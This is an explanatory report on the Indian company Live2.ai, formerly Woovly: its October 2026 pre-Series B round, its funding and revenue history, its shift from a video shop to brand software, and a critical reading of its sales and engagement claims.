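# Live2.ai's Rs 130 crore funding round of October 2026

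## What Live2.ai announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Live2.ai is a software company in Bengaluru, India. Brands subscribe to its software to track what people post about them on social media and to let shoppers buy through some of those posts and videos. News broke on 27 October 2026 that it had raised Rs 130 crore, about $14 million, in a "pre-Series B" round led by IvyCap Ventures, an Indian venture capital firm. Some early investors sold their shares in the deal. Citing the company's statement, the Indian business outlet VCCircle reported in *Sony Innovation Fund-backed Live2.ai raises pre-Series B round* (2026) that Live2.ai plans to spend the part of the money it received on AI agents, on winning large brands as customers, and on cloud infrastructure and staff in North America, Europe and Asia. J Venkat, Neha Suyal and Yash Arora founded the business, which was called Woovly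 until 2024.

### Crores, rounds and shares

A lakh is a hundred thousand and a crore is ten million, so Rs 130 crore is Rs 1.3 billion. Indian companies switch between these units and Western ones, sometimes within minutes. Xelpmoc Design and Tech, a listed technology company that took an early stake in Live2.ai, did so in its *Q4 & FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Srinivas Koora, gave one startup's revenue for a quarter as 320 lakh rupees (3.2 crore) and Xelpmoc's own as 10.8 million (1.08 crore).

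Dollar equivalents also need care because the rupee has fallen. The sums VCCircle reported work out to about Rs 71 to the dollar in 2019 and about Rs 93 in October 2026. Woovly raised $2.5 million in 2019, then worth Rs 17.69 crore. At the 2026 rate, the same rupees would be worth about $1.9 million.

Startups usually raise money in rounds and name the rounds in order. A seed round pays for a first product. A Series A typically follows once there is some sign that customers want it, a Series B pays for expansion, and later rounds continue through the alphabet. The letters originally named the class of share that investors bought in each round. "Pre-Series B" is a label that founders and investors choose themselves for a round before a Series B, and it doesn't come from a class of share.

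Round sizes vary accordingly. Woovly's $2.5 million round in 2019 was a pre-Series A. In May 2026 the investors True Global Ventures and Accel used the same label for a $9 million round in Sprouts.ai, a maker of AI sales software, in a release on PR Newswire (2026). A month later the call-assistant company Equal AI raised $30 million in a full Series B, which VCCircle's *AI call assistant startup Equal raises Series B funding* (2026) put at about Rs 286 crore. Live2.ai's $14 million pre-Series B falls between those two amounts, but the label supports no further conclusion, including about how much the investors thought the whole company was worth. The last earlier round in VCCircle's account is the 2019 pre-Series A, with no Series A before the pre-Series B. This is not irregular, and Live2.ai may never have raised a Series A.

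A more important distinction is who receives the money. Primary capital is money a company raises by selling newly created shares. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells shares to a new investor and keeps the proceeds, so the company receives nothing.

Suppose a company has 100,000 shares worth Rs 1,000 each. An investor spends Rs 2 crore, half on 10,000 new shares from the company and half on 10,000 existing shares from an early backer. The headline figure is Rs 2 crore, but the company receives only Rs 1 crore. There are now 110,000 shares. The investor owns 20,000 of them, or 18 per cent, and the stake of a founder with 50,000 shares has fallen from 50 per cent to 45 per cent. If the investor had spent the whole Rs 2 crore on new shares, the founder's stake would have fallen to 42 per cent and the company would have received twice as much cash. Founders therefore have a reason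 to like secondary sales, and so do early backers who have waited years for a return.

Koora told shareholders in Xelpmoc's *Q4 FY '23 Earnings Conference Call* (2023) that Woovly had failed to find new investors and that an existing one had then put in about Rs 10 crore through a rights issue. A rights issue offers new shares to existing shareholders, so this was primary capital, which went to the company. The October 2026 round mixed primary and secondary money, so the company received only part of the Rs 130 crore. Live2.ai did not disclose how much.

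### Subscriptions, revenue and goods sold

Subscription businesses often report their size as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. ARR can differ widely from revenue, which is what a company earned over a past period.

Suppose a software supplier starts its year on 1 April with five brands that each pay Rs 1 lakh a month. Five more join on 1 October at the same price. By 31 March the supplier has earned Rs 90 lakh, with Rs 60 lakh from the first five and Rs 30 lakh from the rest. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR) that day is Rs 120 lakh, the amount all ten brands would pay over the next twelve months if none left. If three cancel the next morning, ARR falls to Rs 84 lakh, but last year's revenue doesn't change. A growing company's ARR is normally higher than its revenue. No accounting standard defines ARR, so each company decides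 what counts as recurring.

Koora put Live2.ai's ARR at $4.1 million on the June 2026 call, according to Xelpmoc's record. That doesn't mean the company earned $4.1 million in the year to March. He added that the business was "EBITDA positive", meaning it took in more than it spent, before interest, tax and the writing-down of assets. He used different measures for three other startups on the call, so the four businesses can't be ranked on these figures. For Mihup, a voice-AI company, he gave a "contracted ARR" of Rs 1 billion, which commonly includes signed contracts that customers have not yet begun to pay for. He gave one quarter's revenue for a publishing startup and a full year's revenue for a training company.

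A marketplace, where many sellers offer goods on one site, also has a figure for the total value of goods sold. If a shopper pays Rs 1,000 for a lipstick and the marketplace keeps a 15 per cent commission, the value of goods sold is Rs 1,000 and the marketplace's revenue is Rs 150. Live2.ai ran a shopping marketplace before it sold software, and by Koora's account it still had one in June 2026. He gave an ARR in his opening remarks that June, in Xelpmoc's *Q2 and H1 FY '25 Earnings Conference Call* (2024) and in Xelpmoc's *Q2 & H1 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), but he did not give a value for goods sold in any of the three, so the ARR figures don't show how the marketplace was doing.

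Sales made through the software can similarly be confused with the supplier's revenue. When a brand sells a Rs 1,000 lipstick through a video on its own site, the sale is the brand's revenue. The software supplier earns its subscription fee, plus a commission if the contract includes one.

### One product launch, seen through the software

Chandni, an invented cosmetics brand, launches a tinted sunscreen. Within a week, people publish 1,000 posts, comments and reviews about it on Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and shopping sites.

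Social listening is the collection and analysis of such public material. Software gathers the posts that mention Chandni or show its packaging, then sorts them by subject and tone. Suppliers often subtract the percentage of critical posts from the percentage of favourable ones to get a "net sentiment". If 60 per cent are favourable, 25 per cent critical and 15 per cent neutral, the net sentiment is +35. If people wrote 5,000 posts that week about tinted sunscreens of all brands, Chandni's 1,000 give it a "share of voice" of 20 per cent. Both numbers depend on how accurately the software sorts the posts. For example, a program that takes "great" literally will count the complaint "great, now I look like a ghost" as favourable. According to its product page, *Effortless Social Media Management*, Live2.ai offers a social listening tool that tracks mentions, keywords and images as they appear,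 summarises them, estimates their tone and compares the brand with its competitors.

One of the 1,000 posts is a customer's photo of herself at the beach with the tube in her hand. This is user-generated content (UGC), which is material about a brand made by people outside the company. The term also covers reviews and the work of creators, people who post for a following, sometimes for pay. Marketers like UGC because shoppers tend to trust other customers more than advertisements. The customer owns her photo, so Chandni has to ask her before using it on its own site. Once the customer agrees, the photo is "rights-cleared". If Chandni has paid a creator, it also has to check that the post is labelled as advertising.

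Another post is a forty-second video in which a creator tries on the third shade. With her permission, Chandni puts it on its own website as a shoppable video, with a product link over the picture that viewers can tap to add the shade to their basket. A shoppable social wall, one of Live2.ai's products, is a grid of such posts on a brand's site, each with its own product link.

Then, on Thursday, complaints jump. A fixed rule could handle part of this by emailing the marketing manager if more than fifty critical posts arrive in an hour. An AI agent can take on a wider job. Chandni's staff give it a goal, to find out why complaints rose and propose a response, and an AI model works out the steps. It searches the week's posts and groups the complaints, most of which concern one shade that leaves a white cast on darker skin. It looks up which videos on the website feature that shade, drafts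 a reply to the customers and suggests taking the videos down. Because nobody wrote that sequence in advance, an agent can handle a problem that no one foresaw, but an early mistake can also affect the later steps. If the model misreads the complaints when grouping them, it will pick the wrong videos and draft the wrong public reply.

Any brand that buys an agent therefore has to consider how much the agent may do without a person. Live2.ai's home page, *The AI-Native Social Content Intelligence Operating System*, lists eight agents, including one for detecting crises and one for "autonomous response". It also describes a review stage at which staff can approve or override what an agent proposes. The company calls the combination of listening, analysis and recommended action "social intelligence".

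### Where the figures come from

Almost all public information about Live2.ai's business originally comes from the company itself. Its shares are not listed, so it publishes no quarterly results. Outsiders learn of its claims through the press, its website and Xelpmoc's stock-exchange filings.

The press report is good evidence of what the company announced. VCCircle attributed the spending plans to the statement and quoted Venkat, the chief executive, by name. The size of the round and the lead investor are probably correct too, since IvyCap would have good reason to object to a wrong figure. The article doesn't give a valuation, revenue or the names of the people who sold. Its background material also needs checking against other records, because it gives the 2019 round as the company's last publicly reported one, although Koora had described the Rs 10 crore rights issue to investors in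 May 2023 and Xelpmoc had filed the transcript with the exchanges.

The website is the best source for what Live2.ai sells and how it wants buyers to see it, but a weaker source for how well the product performs. In November 2026 a banner on *The AI-Native Social Content Intelligence Operating System* repeated the sum raised and the name of the lead investor. A sample dashboard on the same page shows "AI-assisted conversion" up 218 per cent against a baseline that the company does not define. *Effortless Social Media Management* advertises a "10x monthly increase in engagement". Read literally, that would turn a hundred comments in January into a hundred billion by October, so it must mean something else, but the company gives no method that would explain it. The company also lists security certifications, but the real evidence for those would be the auditor's report. The most useful line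 for an outsider may be the copyright notice at the foot of the product page, which names Woovly India Pvt Ltd. Indian private companies have to file annual accounts with the Registrar of Companies, and accounts under that name would be much better evidence of revenue than any figure for annual recurring revenue (ARR).

Xelpmoc's filings supply the dated business figures that the announcement lacks. The company has been listed on India's two main stock exchanges since 2019, the year in which Woovly became the fifth of its startups to attract institutional money, according to Xelpmoc's *Annual Report 2021-22*. Under the market regulator's disclosure rules, it files transcripts of its calls with investors. A transcript shows that a named officer gave a figure on a particular day, but the figure's accuracy depends on the startup. Sandipan Chattopadhyay, Xelpmoc's chief executive, said in November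 2024 that the company passes on only what its startups have told it or what is already public. Xelpmoc also has an interest in good news about its startups, because it owns stakes in them. In March 2026 it valued those stakes at Rs 726.8 million, against operating revenue of Rs 10.8 million for the quarter.

The transcripts also contain errors. Woovly is a "video conferencing marketplace" in the November 2024 transcript, but the term in later ones is "video commerce". The number of customers is harder to explain. According to Xelpmoc and its later transcript, Koora gave an ARR of $3.2 million in November 2025 and $4.1 million in June 2026, with 245 brands both times. If those figures are right, the average brand went from paying about $13,100 a year to about $16,700. That could happen if big clients bought more and as many brands joined as left. But Koora's list of notable clients gained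 Unilever between the two calls, and it seems at least as likely that somebody updated the ARR in the script but not the number of brands.

The $4.1 million figure was also nearly five months old when the round became public. Since that call, Xelpmoc has issued two investor presentations, which Tickertape, a stock-information site, dates to 14 August and 13 November 2026, so a newer figure may exist. VCCircle's October count of "more than 200" brands is consistent with Koora's 245, but both numbers probably came from the company, so the match only weakly confirms either.

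## 2017 to 2023: Woovly, a consumer app that became a shop

Live2.ai began as Woovly, a site where people kept bucket lists. A user might list a scuba dive, find others with the same wish and look for a way to do it. Woovly treated each wish as a possible sale and put users in touch with local businesses that could fulfil it, according to TechStory's *Social discovery platform Woovly raises $2.5 mn*. Venkat said at the time, before Woovly sold cosmetics, that the next step was to sign up as many of those businesses as possible and let them sell through the platform.

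### Three starting dates and a changing list of founders

Published accounts differ on when Woovly started. eChai Ventures' founder biography, *Neha Suyal*, gives 2017. Inc42's *Social Commerce Startup Woovly In Talks To Raise $5 Mn Funding* (2022) gives 2019, and *Woovly Secures Funding From Sony Innovation Fund, SOSV, RTAF And ViNners* (Shanthi, 2023) gives 2020.

The dates probably refer to different events. Xelpmoc started working with Woovly in 2018, according to Xelpmoc's *Annual Report for Financial Year 2019-20* (2020), so the business existed before 2019. The bucket-list site formally launched in February 2019. The shop followed during the pandemic, which fits the 2020 date. Several articles about the November 2023 funding give that date in nearly identical wording, so they probably took it from one press release that dated the company from the start of the shop. The most likely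 founding date is therefore 2017, although the only source for it is one biography.

Suyal and Venkat appear as founders throughout. TechStory and an undated article by NFAPost, an Indian news site, add a third, Hithendra R, but Inc42 named only the first two in early 2022. By October 2026 the third founder listed was Yash Arora, who is in none of the accounts from before 2024. The simplest explanation is that Hithendra left and Arora joined later and received the title of co-founder. Neither the company nor the press has explained the change.

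### Software in exchange for shares

Woovly got some of its early software from Xelpmoc, which took shares as part of its payment. Xelpmoc built a system that summarized long texts and a tool that picked out names, places and other key items in a sentence. On a bucket-list site, a tool like that could turn "I want to dive in the Andamans" into an activity and a place, which the site could then match with other users or a diving school.

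Xelpmoc calls this arrangement "Tech for Equity". Capitalmind (2021), an Indian investment site, wrote that Xelpmoc gives startups "everything other than money". Koora told shareholders in May 2023 that the startup pays Xelpmoc's costs in cash and its profit margin in shares. Suppose an app costs Xelpmoc Rs 50 lakh to build and Xelpmoc would normally charge Rs 65 lakh. The startup pays Rs 50 lakh in cash and gives Xelpmoc shares in place of the other Rs 15 lakh. The startup saves cash when it has little, and if it fails, Xelpmoc has covered its own wages and lost only the margin.

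As Koora described it in Xelpmoc's *Q2 FY23 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), the startup first issues preference shares, which Xelpmoc can convert into ordinary shares as it delivers the work. If Xelpmoc decides not to keep a stake, the startup buys the preference shares back at cost.

Xelpmoc invested in Woovly in 2019. In March 2020 it held 13.74 per cent, at a recorded cost of Rs 572,030, and valued the stake at Rs 3.75 crore, about 66 times as much. That multiple overstates the gain, because the recorded cost probably leaves out the profit Xelpmoc gave up on the work. The gain was also unrealised. Xelpmoc valued its stake in Fortigo, a trucking startup, at Rs 22.6 crore in March 2022, but by November 2023 Fortigo had closed and Xelpmoc had written the investment off. By then Xelpmoc was turning to corporate clients, and its chief executive, Sandipan Chattopadhyay, acknowledged that it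 had been subsidising its work for startups.

### A shop made of short videos

The founders switched from experiences to shopping during the pandemic, when few people could travel. In early 2022 Woovly sold fashion, cosmetics and accessories from more than 220 direct-to-consumer brands, which sell online themselves instead of relying on retailers. It targeted shoppers outside India's biggest cities. In its profile on the recruitment site Wellfound, *Woovly, Shop Socially*, the company argued that these shoppers find written product catalogues hard to use, and it intended to use videos instead.

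A sale began with a creator who had a small following, called a "micro" or "nano" influencer. She might film herself trying a lipstick and upload the video. Woovly's software then detected the product and tagged the brand, according to NFAPost. The company did not publish its method, but software of this kind often compares video frames with catalogue photos, and it can confuse two shades of the same lipstick. The tag led to the brand's store inside the Woovly app, where a viewer could buy the lipstick without going to another site. Woovly kept part of the price.

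The creator's payment came last. Woovly paid cash to creators whose videos brought "traction and sales", according to Xelpmoc's *Annual Report for Financial Year 2021-22* (2022), so creators may also have earned something from videos that people watched without buying. The rates are not public. Suyal told NFAPost that trust drives this kind of commerce, and an investor, Kabir Kochhar of Anthill Ventures, praised the incentives for "authentic" videos. But a creator who earns more when a lipstick sells has a reason not to mention that it smudges, so the payments could also have undermined the trust the shop depended on.

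The number of creators grew quickly, by the company's count. NFAPost reported more than 18,000, and the Wellfound profile listed more than 30,000, who had made 1.2 million videos, or about 40 each. Koora gave 40,000 in May 2023 and 54,000 that November, in Xelpmoc's *Q2 and H1 FY '24 Earnings Conference Call* (2023). By his figures, monthly video views fell 40 per cent over the same period, from 319 million to 192 million. Unless Woovly changed how it counted, average monthly views per creator fell by more than half in six months.

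That makes another claim from November 2023 hard to accept as it stands. The company told the press that its user base had grown 600 per cent in 18 months, to seven times its earlier size. The Wellfound profile, which probably dates from mid-2022, listed more than 7 million registered users. Seven times that is 49 million, but Koora had given "more than 8 million" users in May 2023. Woovly did not define the figure and may have been counting something narrower than registered users, such as people who opened the app in a given month.

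### What "ARR" measured

Venkat told NFAPost that Woovly had reached "$2 million ARR" within six months of opening the shop and was growing 30 per cent a month. NFAPost spelled out ARR as "Accounting Rate of Return", which can't be right because that is a percentage, the yearly profit on an investment divided by its cost. Annual recurring revenue doesn't fit well either, because shoppers had no subscription to renew.

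In November 2022, Koora said Woovly had a "GMV ARR" of about $12 million, then gave its "annualized run rate" as Rs 100 crore, roughly the same sum. GMV is gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods sold. A run rate scales a recent period, such as a month, up to a year. "ARR" at Woovly therefore meant the yearly value of goods sold if sales continued at their current pace.

The company's own income was much smaller. The Wellfound profile put $10.3 million of "GMV ARR" beside $1.4 million of "net ARR", so Woovly apparently kept about 14 cents of each dollar that shoppers spent. (The profile can be dated because Koora's $12 million was 16 per cent above the previous quarter, and that works out to $10.3 million for the spring of 2022.)

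Venkat did not say whether his $2 million was goods sold or Woovly's income, but it was almost certainly goods sold. If Woovly had been keeping $2 million a year at a 14 per cent share, shoppers would have been spending over $14 million a year, more than they were spending a year or so later. Goods worth $2 million a year come to about $167,000 a month, and at the same 14 per cent share Woovly's income would have been about $270,000 a year.

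Growth of 30 per cent a month did not last. At that rate, $2 million would have grown about 23-fold in a year, to $47 million. Koora reported growth of about 6.5 times in the year to September 2022. Woovly still met its target, reported by Inc42 early that year, of Rs 100 crore in "ARR" by September. More than 100,000 people bought something that month. At a yearly pace of Rs 100 crore, they spent about Rs 830 each, of which Woovly would have kept around Rs 115 before paying staff and any other costs.

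### The money raised, and the missing Series A

Woovly's first known investor was SOSV, an American venture capital firm, which put in $350,000 and took the company into MOX, its training programme for startups. Duane Park, an investment firm started by Anurag Bhargava of India Equity Partners, then led the $2.5 million round of 2019. That figure may have included SOSV's earlier money, because Wellfound's *Woovly, Shop Socially Funding* lists rounds of $350,000, $1.15 million and $1 million, which add up to $2.5 million.

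NFAPost later put the total at $3.6 million and named Anthill Ventures, ViNners and Sana Ventures among the investors. The additional money was therefore either $750,000 or $1.1 million, depending on whether the 2019 figure already included SOSV's $350,000. Woovly was by then seeking a $10 million Series A and had "partial commitment" from Anthill and others.

In early 2022 Inc42, citing unnamed sources, reported that Woovly was in advanced talks with Shiprocket, a delivery-services company, over a $5 million round, with a $20 million Series A to follow by April or May. Woovly declined to comment. The amounts were plausible at the time, since its rival Trell had raised $45 million the previous July. But investors then became more cautious, and Indian technology startups raised $18.2 billion in 2022, down 30 per cent from 2021, according to industry figures in Xelpmoc's *Annual Report for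 Financial Year 2022-23* (2023).

Woovly ended up raising Rs 10 crore (about $1.2 million) from one of its largest existing investors through a rights issue, which Koora described in May 2023. He said the price valued the company at about $4 million (roughly Rs 33 crore).

Xelpmoc put in no cash, and its records show its stake in Woovly falling from 13.74 per cent in March 2022 to 8.96 per cent a year later, while the recorded cost stayed at Rs 572,030. Xelpmoc had apparently neither bought nor sold shares, so the fall implies that Woovly issued new ones, raising its share count by about 53 per cent. The rights issue alone would explain a rise of 30 to 43 per cent, depending on whether the $4 million included the new money. The rest may be shares issued to Anthill and the other investors NFAPost named, if they had first invested through convertible loans.

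On 10 November 2023 Koora told shareholders about another round, of about Rs 11 crore ($1.3 million), which valued Woovly at about $20 million before the new money. He didn't name the investors. Seventeen days later Shanthi reported that Woovly had raised an undisclosed sum from Sony Innovation Fund, SOSV, RTAF and ViNners. Indian Startup News' *Social commerce platform Woovly raises funding led by Sony Innovation Fund* described all four as leading the round. This was very probably the same round.

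On paper, Woovly's value had risen fivefold within months, but from an artificially low starting point. Koora said the rights issue had reused the price of an earlier round, and the buyer was an existing shareholder in a company that had failed to attract other investors. The $20 million valuation is better evidence of what new investors thought Woovly was worth, though they invested only about $1.3 million.

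The Series A almost certainly never closed, at least not before 2024. Neither of the 2023 deals came near $10 million, and no report called either of them a Series A. No later list of investors includes Shiprocket. Inc42's *Social Commerce Startup Woovly Raises Fresh Capital To Enter New Lifestyle Verticals*, which covered the November 2023 round, mentioned the Shiprocket talks only as something Inc42 had reported the year before. Adding the two 2023 deals to the stated $3.6 million gives about $6 million for Woovly's entire period as a consumer business.

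The company told the press it would use the Sony money to improve the shop and expand into fashion and home decor, though it had already been selling fashion in early 2022. Koora was more ambitious on the November call with shareholders, where he forecast that sales of goods would reach an annual rate of $48 million by March 2025, four times the rate in September 2022. He also said Woovly wanted to offer brands software to run their own video selling. That software soon became its main business.

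## 2024 to 2025: from running a shop to selling software to brands

On 15 February 2024 Woovly launched Live2.ai in the app store of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs other businesses' online shops. The app let shop owners upload short videos, attach products to them and show them on their own pages without writing code. According to Shopify's *Live2.ai ‑ Shoppable Videos*, the videos could run in a row, fill a grid or float in a small window over the page. The app also offered live selling. In *What is Live2.ai*, an early introduction on its website, the company described the service as part of Woovly and promised brands something like TikTok Shop, the store inside the video app TikTok, on their own sites.

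The method came from Woovly's own shop, but the customer was now the brand.

### Who pays, and for what

Woovly's shop earned money only when somebody bought something. It kept about 14 per cent of the price, or around Rs 115 a month per buyer at its 2022 pace, and had to use that money to attract shoppers and pay creators. A brand that subscribes to Live2.ai already has visitors, goods and often videos. Live2.ai spends mostly on engineers, support staff, salespeople and the servers that store and stream the videos.

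Shopify lists a free plan with ten videos and 1,000 views, and three paid plans. Starter costs $39 a month and covers 10,000 views, Growth costs $99 and covers 100,000, and the top plan costs $399 and covers 500,000. Beyond those limits, shops pay $4 to $6 per thousand views, depending on the plan. Growth is cheaper than Starter for shops with more than 20,000 views; a shop with 25,000 would pay $129 on Starter. At the exchange rate of early 2024, one Growth subscription came to about Rs 8,200 a month, roughly what the old shop kept from 70 buyers.

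The change also moved risk from Woovly to the brands. In the old shop, a brand paid commission only when a product sold. A subscriber pays whether or not its products sell, and pays more if many people watch, even if nobody buys. Live2.ai therefore has a steadier income, but it has to persuade brands that the videos raise sales, and a small shop on a monthly plan can leave quickly if they don't.

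The first subscribers included several such shops. The app had 13 reviews, with an average of 4.8 stars out of five. Shopify displayed five of them in full, all from India, including reviews by KeeBee Organics and XO Curls. Most of the five praised the ease of use and the support. Four date from 6 to 8 August 2024, so the company had probably just asked its customers for reviews.

### One company, two names

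VCCircle dates the changes of business and name to 2024, and the Shopify launch fits that. But Koora was still calling the startup Woovly on 2 June 2025. In Xelpmoc's *Q4 and FY '25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), he said it had two businesses, a video marketplace for lifestyle products and Live2.ai, its "SaaS offering" (software as a service, which customers rent and the supplier runs on its own servers). He repeated this description almost word for word in November 2025 and June 2026. Xelpmoc's *Annual Report for the financial year 2024-25* (2025) describes only an e-commerce platform in its entry on Woovly, although Chattopadhyay discusses Live2.ai's progress later in the report.

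The company began trading as Live2.ai in 2024 but kept Woovly India Pvt Ltd as its legal name.

It is less clear whether the marketplace was still operating. Xelpmoc may have reused an old description, since the annual report's entry lists SOSV and Anthill as investors but omits Sony, whose fund had invested almost two years earlier. Live2.ai's product menu in 2025 had no Woovly shop, but it did include Live2Shop.tv, which could be the marketplace under another name. If the marketplace was open, it was probably small. Koora gave no figure for goods sold in his opening remarks in June 2025, two months after the deadline for his forecast of $48 million a year.

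### From a customer's photo to a purchase

Koora named two core products in June 2025, the Shoppable Social Wall and Social Media Publishing and Reporting. The wall first collects content from what Live2.ai advertises as more than ten sources, including Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest, in *Build Trust, Increase Engagement & Boost Conversions with Live2.ai Social Wall*. Suppose the wall's software finds the customer's beach photo of Chandni's sunscreen, and the invented brand's staff want it on their site.

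They still need her permission, which should be explicit, according to Shopify's guide to user-generated content. Live2.ai sells a "Rights Manager" for this step but doesn't explain how it works. *UGC rights management*, from the rival supplier Flockler, describes software that tracks approvals through public comments. The brand asks under the photo, the customer agrees in her own words, and the software stores her answer with the date and time, so the brand has a record even if she later makes her account private.

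Flockler offers this only for Instagram and X, because those two give outside software reliable access to comments. Live2.ai's wall draws on many more sources, so Chandni may have to ask the maker of a TikTok clip some other way. A comment also may not give a brand all the permission it needs. The customer may have agreed to the use of a photo that a friend took, and someone who replies "yes, of course!" to a question about the website hasn't clearly agreed to a screen in a department store. Live2.ai promotes the wall for large displays and the photos for "all marketing channels", so a careful brand would list those uses when it asks.

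The next step after permission is the product tag, which points to an entry in the shop's catalogue. The entry supplies the current price and availability, so an outdated one can send the shopper to a product that has sold out. Ballard Spahr (2026), a US law firm, advises retailers using Instagram's own shopping tags to register each product as a separate item, because creators can't tag it otherwise. If a sunscreen comes in several shades, a tag that leads to the wrong one is not much more useful than no tag.

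The same firm says Instagram drew criticism for an earlier feature, Shop the Look, which added shopping links to creators' posts without asking them. Some links led to cheap lookalikes of what the creator was wearing. A customer who lets Chandni show her photo could reasonably object if the tag sells a product she has never used.

The last step is to record what visitors do. To connect a tap with a purchase, the Shopify app requests access to visitors' browsing behaviour, a cookie that identifies each browser, and every order from the past 60 days. It could then find that a browser used to play a video on Monday was used to place an order on Thursday. Live2.ai doesn't publish its rule for deciding whether the video gets credit for that order, and a generous rule can make almost any video appear to sell well.

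The publishing and reporting tool sends out the brand's own posts. Staff draft a post with the help of AI, schedule it on a calendar and pass it to a colleague for approval. The software publishes it on several networks and gathers the comments and messages in one inbox, where staff can answer the angry or urgent ones first. Live2.ai claims in *Effortless Social Media Management* that brands publish more than 50 per cent faster and cut the time to a first reply by over 80 per cent. The tool has little to do with Woovly's old shop and is closer to the AI agents of 2026 than the shoppable videos are.

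### Do the videos raise sales?

Live2.ai advertises a 274 per cent increase in conversions for the social wall. If 2.6 per cent of a shop's visitors buy, a 274 per cent increase would raise that conversion rate to 9.7 per cent, which is hard to believe for a whole shop. The company does not give the number of visitors or a comparison group. It lists the figure under "Key Industry Performance Results", so the result may not come from its own customers.

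Its other numbers mostly measure attention. *What is Live2.ai* credits the videos with a 140-fold boost in engagement and, at one unnamed brand, a 1,932 per cent rise in "product discovery". The figure closest to sales is a sevenfold rise in items added to carts, but shoppers abandon many carts. The company also says user-generated content influences 79 per cent of consumers when they buy. Figures like that normally come from surveys, and people often don't know what influences them.

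A supplier can easily show a large increase in purchases by comparing the wrong groups. Suppose 10,000 people visit Chandni's site in a month and 2,000 of them watch a video. Six per cent of the watchers buy, placing 120 orders, and 2 per cent of the other 8,000 buy, placing 160. Watchers buy three times as often, which a supplier could advertise as a 200 per cent increase. But people who have already decided to buy sunscreen are more likely to press play, so many of the 120 would have bought without the video.

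An A/B test deals with this problem by showing the video to one randomly chosen group of visitors and hiding it from another. Chandni compares everyone in the two groups, including people in the first group who never pressed play. The first group places 280 orders from 10,000 visitors, a conversion rate of 2.8 per cent. If the group without the video converts at 2.6 per cent, the video's effect is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 extra orders. A dashboard that attributes every watcher's purchase to the video would show 120 extra orders.

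Even the difference of 20 might be luck, because if the video had no effect, nearly four in ten tests with 10,000 visitors in each group would show a gap at least that large. Chandni would need about 103,000 visitors per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 points at the usual significance level. Live2.ai's Starter plan is for shops with fewer than 200,000 visits a month, so most of its subscribers would have to run the test for well over a month.

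A small effect could still justify the subscription. If Chandni makes Rs 500 on each extra order, 20 extra orders would earn it Rs 10,000, while Starter costs about Rs 3,600 at the October 2026 exchange rate. With only five, it would lose money. The brand needs to know how many extra orders it is getting, and it can't work that out from a threefold difference between watchers and everyone else.

Videowise, a competitor of Live2.ai, reports a more believable result. It says conversion rose 19 per cent and "RPS", presumably revenue per session, rose 10 per cent at Kopari, a skincare brand that Videowise had helped to run several A/B tests. A 19 per cent rise from a base of 2.6 per cent would bring conversion to about 3.1 per cent. If the conversion and RPS figures come from the same test, the average order shrank by about 8 per cent, so the rise in conversion overstates the gain in revenue.

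Videowise doesn't give the number of visitors or the length of the tests. Kopari had also switched from another supplier, so the tests may have compared two video tools rather than video with no video. Suppliers choose which customers to feature, so a brand whose test failed is unlikely to appear on a supplier's website.

Shoppable video probably does help some shops, especially those selling products that photos show poorly, such as a cream whose look on skin matters. How much it helps Live2.ai's customers is unknown. The company could find out at little cost by hiding the videos from a random tenth of visitors, since its software already controls what appears on the page.

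### What the brands paid

In June 2025 Koora put Live2.ai's annual recurring revenue (ARR) at $2.4 million, from 280 brands. At its September 2022 pace, the shop had been earning about $1.6 million a year from $12 million of goods. By these figures, within about 16 months of the Shopify launch the software was earning more than the shop had.

Xelpmoc gave a slightly higher figure in its annual report that September, and Koora updated it on two later calls. The last column shows average ARR per brand.

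| Date of disclosure | ARR | Brands | ARR per brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | $2.4 million | 280 | $8,600 |
| 5 September 2025 | $2.6 million | 280 | $9,300 |
| 14 November 2025 | $3.2 million | 245 | $13,100 |
| 1 June 2026 | $4.1 million | 245 | $16,700 |

The stock-market site Multibagg, in *Xelpmoc FY26 revenue slips 4.1% as Q4 jumps 52.8% YoY*, put the latest ARR at $1.1 million, but Xelpmoc's transcript has $4.1 million. Multibagg most likely got a digit wrong. Its figure would mean that Live2.ai had lost two-thirds of its recurring revenue in under seven months, while Koora was calling the ARR "impressive".

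ARR grew by 71 per cent in the year to June 2026. If all 280 brands had been on the $399 Shopify plan in June 2025, their subscriptions would have come to $1.34 million a year, a little over half of the ARR Koora reported. The rest must have come from charges for extra views or, more likely, from larger contracts that Live2.ai negotiated directly. If 240 of the brands had paid $99 a month, the other 40 would have had to pay about $53,000 a year each, and losing one of them would have reduced ARR by as much as losing 44 of the smaller customers.

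This would also explain how ARR rose by a third between June and November 2025 while the number of brands fell by 35. Thirty-five shops on the $99 plan bring in less than $42,000 a year, under 2 per cent of the June total, so Live2.ai could have lost them, or stopped serving them, with little effect on its income. But the brand count is the less reliable number in the table, since Xelpmoc may not have updated it each time.

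In June 2025, Koora named Henkel, Shiseido, L'Oréal, Samsonite, the Titan Group, Decathlon and Diageo as clients, which is consistent with a few large contracts. But a contract with a multinational can be small, because the company may buy software for one brand in one country. The October 2026 announcement, for example, named Schwarzkopf, Henkel's hair-care brand. Shiseido and Diageo were missing from Koora's client list in November 2025. The 2026 announcement included Shiseido but not Diageo, so Shiseido's absence from the earlier list doesn't prove that it had left.

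Koora also described Live2.ai as "EBITDA positive" on all three calls. The measure, short for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, leaves out the cost of long-lasting assets such as software. Suppose a software company takes in $2.4 million and spends $2.3 million on wages, servers and sales. Its EBITDA is $100,000. If its accountants treat $300,000 of the engineers' wages as an investment in new software, EBITDA rises to $400,000, although the company has exactly as much cash as before. A business with positive EBITDA can therefore still be running out of money. (The annual report has "EBITA positive", which would be a stricter measure because it counts depreciation as a cost, but this is probably a typing error.)

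Koora gave no amount. In June 2025 he applied the term to Live2.ai, which he had just described as one of Woovly's two businesses. Woovly as a whole could have been making a loss if the marketplace was losing money, or if the founders' salaries were not counted in the software business's costs.

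## 2026: how the platform reads social media and acts on it

By October 2026, Live2.ai's home page, *The Operating System for Social Commerce*, listed twelve modules. One was the videos and social walls that the company had sold since 2024. Eight of the twelve collect and interpret what people post, and the other four use posts to sell things. Brands rent the combination as a cloud service. The company calls it an operating system, though it has little in common with Windows or Android.

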